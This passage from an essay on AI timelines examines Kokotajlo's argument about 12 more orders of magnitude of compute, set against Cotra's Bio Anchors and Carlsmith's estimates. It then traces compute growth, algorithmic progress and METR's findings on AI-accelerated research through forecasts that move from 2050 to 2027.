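Repeated failure should lower anyone's hopes for the next attempt, but the reader's hopes fall too late and too suddenly. Suppose she spreads her 60% evenly from 7 to 12 OOMs, reserves 2% for the possibility that even rerunning evolution would fail, as Kokotajlo did in his drawing, and spreads the other 18% evenly from 13 to 18 OOMs, where Cotra's evolution anchor lies. Her estimate for the next OOM then rises with each failure, reaching one in three for the twelfth after 11 have failed. If the twelfth fails too, her estimate more than halves, to 15% for the thirteenth.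 But the number 12 came from the median of Cotra's curve, as the reviewers had noted, and not from anything known about AI. Shimi's reasoning would support an earlier, more gradual decline that moves probability towards smaller amounts of compute, as Kokotajlo wanted.

The renormalised curve has nearly as steep a drop. With 48% between 7 and 12 OOMs, the chance of success falls from 29% at the twelfth OOM to 15% at the thirteenth. Kokotajlo had acknowledged this steepness in the footnote where he calculated the ten-year shift. The argument against steepness is therefore a separate reason to put more probability on small increases than renormalising would, not a defence of renormalising.

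A better reply than Shimi's, although it supports only part of the curve, is that a reader may have positive grounds for expecting TAI to take between 7 and 12 OOMs. Three of Cotra's anchors, which together carry 60% of her weight, have medians from about 10^31 to 3 × 10^34 FLOP, or roughly 8 to 11.5 OOMs above the projects of 2020. (Cotra put the lowest of them, the short-horizon anchor, at 10^31, a tenth of Epoch AI's figure.) Anyone who trusts those anchors can justify a hump in that range, but not a cliff at the end of it, because Cotra's curves are broad and overlap. Kokotajlo's charge of overconfidence applies much better to the cliff than to the hump, and a reader at 80% could defend something like 25% for 6 OOMs or fewer without accepting his proportional rule.

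### Carlsmith's numbers

All of this assumes the reader answers Question Two with about 80%. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had drafted a report for Open Philanthropy on whether AI might seek and take power from people, gave a lower answer. He published the comments he had received, including Kokotajlo's, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). The two then argued about timelines for AI systems with advanced capabilities that can plan and understand their strategic situation, which is a slightly different target from TAI.

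Carlsmith put 65% on 12 more OOMs being enough and 25% on 6. That leaves 40% for the range from 7 to 12 and 35% for more, so his curve doesn't need a steep section. Kokotajlo drew a curve that fit these totals and had to change Cotra's only a little to get it. He accepted that someone with a lower answer to Question Two can put relatively little probability on the first 6 OOMs. Carlsmith accepted something close to the argument against steepness for anyone who starts from 80%. He had at first misread that argument as requiring half the probability within 12 OOMs to always lie within 6.

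Carlsmith and Kokotajlo still had different dates. Carlsmith's 25% for 6 OOMs translated into about a 20% chance of such systems by 2030, while Kokotajlo's was 50%. Their different answers to Question Two explain little of this gap. If Carlsmith had raised his 65% to Kokotajlo's 90% and spread the increase in proportion, his figure for 6 OOMs would have risen only from 25% to 35%. Kokotajlo reached a higher figure because he gave the first 6 OOMs about as much probability as the next 6, or 45% each, and because he expected developers to cover perhaps 8 OOMs by 2030. His essay argued for the 90% but barely defended these other two judgements. Shimi was therefore right to ask for an argument about 6 OOMs, although he had first asked for the wrong one.

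Kokotajlo thought the difference between 20% and 50% hardly mattered for practical decisions, but Carlsmith thought it could matter a good deal, especially to someone who believes AI is more dangerous if it comes early. Both forecasts also assumed that developers would cover most of the first 6 OOMs by 2030, with better methods making up for any shortfall in hardware.

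## Compute growth and forecasts since 2021

The reviewers doubted that hardware could improve nearly as much as Kokotajlo's scenario required. They also objected to his later note that memory and bandwidth should grow by 12 OOMs along with compute. Bandwidth, the rate at which chips can move data, was improving far more slowly than their speed at arithmetic. The reviewers acknowledged that the five projects might need less bandwidth, but they wanted a rough estimate for each resource.

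The reviewers were right if the 12 OOMs have to come from physical compute. Even an ideal computer must use energy whenever it erases a bit. In a comment on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Vasco Grilo assumed a million erasures per operation and calculated that 10^35 FLOP would take at least 8 × 10^13 kWh. That is 2.8 times the electricity the world generated in 2022, and real chips use much more energy than an ideal computer.

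But Kokotajlo's forecast required only 6 to 8 OOMs by 2030, and better methods could account for some of them. Another commenter, Abram Demski, asked how even that was possible. If the rapid growth of the 2010s was temporary, compute would return to its older trend of about 2 OOMs a decade, and 12 OOMs would take some 75 years. Kokotajlo replied that he was assuming something like the older trend plus a surge in spending, which he thought might reach a trillion dollars by 2030.

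Training compute surged without exotic hardware, as developers bought far more chips and ran them for longer. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that power supplies and chip production would allow a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, nearly 6 OOMs above GPT-3. Its researchers also calculated that moving data between chips would start to waste much of their capacity in runs above roughly 10^28 FLOP and make runs above 10^31 impractical. The reviewers' point about bandwidth is therefore stronger than it looked when Kokotajlo dismissed the premise, because bandwidth could become a problem within the first 6 OOMs above GPT-3.

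### How far into the 12 OOMs?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, went back to Bio Anchors in 2026 to find out why its date now looked about 20 years too late. He used a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had compared a later version of the model with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had in effect expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold, because physical compute grew 3.6-fold and methods became 3.0 times as efficient each year. (The two figures of 3.6 are a coincidence. One is the forecast for effective compute, the other the measured growth of physical compute.)

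A yearly growth factor converts to OOMs by taking its logarithm:

log10(10.7) ≈ 1.03 OOMs a year

log10(3.6) ≈ 0.56 OOMs a year

If both rates have held since the end of 2020, and continue to hold, the milestones fall as follows.

| Measure | OOMs gained by end of 2026 | 6 OOMs | 8 OOMs | 12 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.3 | 2031 | 2035 | 2042 |
| Effective compute | 6.2 | 2026 | 2028 | 2032 |

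The physical figure may be a little low. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, cites Epoch AI's estimate that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which would come to 4.2 OOMs over six years.

Developers are therefore about halfway through the 12 OOMs in effective compute, and between a quarter and a third of the way in physical compute. Effective compute is the right measure for Kokotajlo's claim because the requirements distribution assumes 2020 methods, so later improvements count towards meeting the requirements. He was confident that developers would cover 6 OOMs by 2030, and on these figures they did so in 2026. They should also cover 8 in time. These figures don't show whether 6 or 8 OOMs are enough for TAI.

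### The number Kokotajlo left alone

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of Cotra's error, measured in OOMs. She had expected methods to become only 1.3 times as efficient each year. Her main source was a 2020 study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, had halved about every 16 months. She lengthened this halving time to two or three years because she reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative model that didn't exist yet.

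The adjustment went in the wrong direction, but it explains less than a third of the shortfall. Even halving every 16 months gives only a 1.7-fold gain per year. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was a simple problem, and researchers had already found the easy improvements, while much more room for improvement remained at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she had "done very little research" into these trends and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model.

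Kokotajlo wrote little about the other settings in Ajeya Cotra's model because he judged that the requirements distribution mattered most. For example, he noted that her median date for transformative AI would move only to about 2045 if chip prices kept falling at their historical rate. In the comments he guessed that over the next ten years prices would fall, and algorithms improve, a bit faster than she expected, but he mostly deferred to her.

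At the measured growth rates, effective compute reaches 12 OOMs in 2032. Cotra's median estimate of the compute TAI needs is about that much, so the measured rates alone move her forecast about 20 years earlier. Kokotajlo's argument for an 80% answer to Question Two moved it about 10 years earlier. He was right that her forecast was too late, but the larger error was in her assumed growth rate, which he had accepted.

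Some critics came closer. Nostalgebraist, who had also reviewed Kokotajlo's essay, pointed out how little research lay behind Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress, but only as an aside in a critique about hardware. Marius Hobbhahn, with two more years of data, correctly guessed that the rate would be higher. He also complained that Cotra had entered her growth rates as single values, which made the model overconfident. A range of values for algorithmic progress would have put more probability on early dates.

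### Is effective compute a single quantity?

A LessWrong user replied that Alexander had been too lenient in judging the model. Since 2024, developers have made large gains by having AI models reason at length before answering, which uses compute when the models run rather than during training. The user estimated that GPT-5 took less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability, and that reasoning models seemed to be the cause.

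The user saw this as the kind of change that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had expected to upset Cotra's calculation. Alexander had considered such a change and thought it too small to matter over 12 OOMs. A commenter took a middle position, arguing that reasoning had provided about two years of progress almost for free but can't replace growth in training, because longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. That seems about right when measured by cost, but a model that tracks only training compute either counts the gain as algorithmic progress or misses it.

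The user also objected to the method, arguing that averaging several anchors doesn't help if the reasoning behind them has nothing to do with how AI develops. Rough estimates can work surprisingly well when their errors partly cancel, and five guesses that are each off by a factor of two typically give an answer within a factor of five, but this assumes that every guess is roughly right. The user's example was the evolution anchor, where nematode worms account for more than 90% of the computation. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the result, though he concedes that this may have been luck. The corrected model gives a plausible date, but this adds little support because the date is still a forecast.

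The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, also has doubts about the measure. A claim that a new method saves nine tenths of the compute assumes that the old and new models perform equally well, which depends on the test used to compare them. In August 2026 the group called the idea that training compute is a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught". It now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, but in the group's model each OOM of training compute still adds a constant number of points.

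The table above depends a good deal on the choice of test. If methods had improved only at the AlexNet rate, effective compute would have grown by about 4.7 OOMs by the end of 2026 rather than 6.2. "Halfway" is a reasonable estimate for frontier language models, but it doesn't measure how far developers have come towards TAI.

### Forecasts from 2050 to 2027

Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040 in 2022. A year later, Tom Davidson extended her model in a report published by Open Philanthropy. He included AI that helps with AI research, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. In one of the report's examples, one FLOP in 2025 achieves as much as ten did in 2020. At the measured rate of algorithmic progress, it would achieve as much as about 240. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the median moved to 2030.

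Kokotajlo's forecasts have changed direction over time. His group became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it projected less help from AI before that point. This milestone, called Automated Coder, is reached when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

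AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) partly reversed this, moving Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Coding agents had improved faster than the group expected, and Anthropic's agent Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after release.

In August the group added a simpler method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, guessed that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and set the threshold for Automated Coder at 20. The excess therefore had to grow from 1 to 19:

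log2(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives a date of about May 2028. Separate extrapolations from revenue and from the length of tasks AI can complete gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. All three rely on his guesses about where the threshold lies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts much more. All of them, including Kokotajlo, now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029.

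| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra | TAI | About 2050 |
| 2022 | Cotra | TAI | 2040 |
| 2023 | Davidson | Human-level AI | 2043 |
| 2025 | Crox, using Davidson's model | Human-level AI | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

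### What the November forecast rests on

The main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff examined Anthropic's research for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the calculation behind this. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

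Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysis is done, and is 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check that judgement.

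Lifland and colleagues took the report to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, and simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. A single, heavily redacted estimate moved the forecast a long way, though a 2027 date doesn't depend on the most extreme version of the model.

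Cotra, who now works at METR but didn't work on the report, drew similar conclusions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she explained why doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. At the growth rates above, effective compute grows by 1.03 OOMs a year, of which algorithms supply 0.48. If physical compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling the total requires about 1.5 OOMs a year from algorithms, about three times the current rate. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling algorithmic progress takes about nine times the labour.

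Cotra settled on roughly 10, with a lot of uncertainty, and noted that Anthropic's staff informally reported 12. She wrote that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Kokotajlo had set out to shorten her forecast, and she now takes seriously dates earlier than any he argued for in his essay.

METR's measurements of time horizons point in the same direction but are easier to misread. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's original chart showed it doubling every four months. In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The trend is more reliable than the horizons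 themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

A company also cannot hand over every job that is shorter than a model's horizon. METR (2026) cautioned that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons at 80% success with internal data on real work and found the horizons 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Models are also weak at judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

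### The economy has not transformed yet

An automated AI researcher is not the same as TAI. In Cotra's definition, the economy doubles every two and a half years, or grows about 32% a year, and no large economy is growing at anything near that rate. The definition is demanding partly because AI has to spread through the economy before it is met, so a company could train a transformative model well before its effects appeared in national statistics.

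Still, if 6 OOMs had been enough, developers should be able to train such a model about now. Kokotajlo had put 45% of his probability on 6 OOMs or fewer and 45% on 7 to 12, while Carlsmith had put 25% and 40% on the same ranges. Suppose both now ruled out the first 6 OOMs, which would be somewhat hasty, then renormalised and spread the 7-to-12 share evenly up to 12. At 1.03 OOMs a year, Kokotajlo's median would fall in mid-2030 and Carlsmith's in early 2032, a gap of about two years due to their disagreement about requirements.
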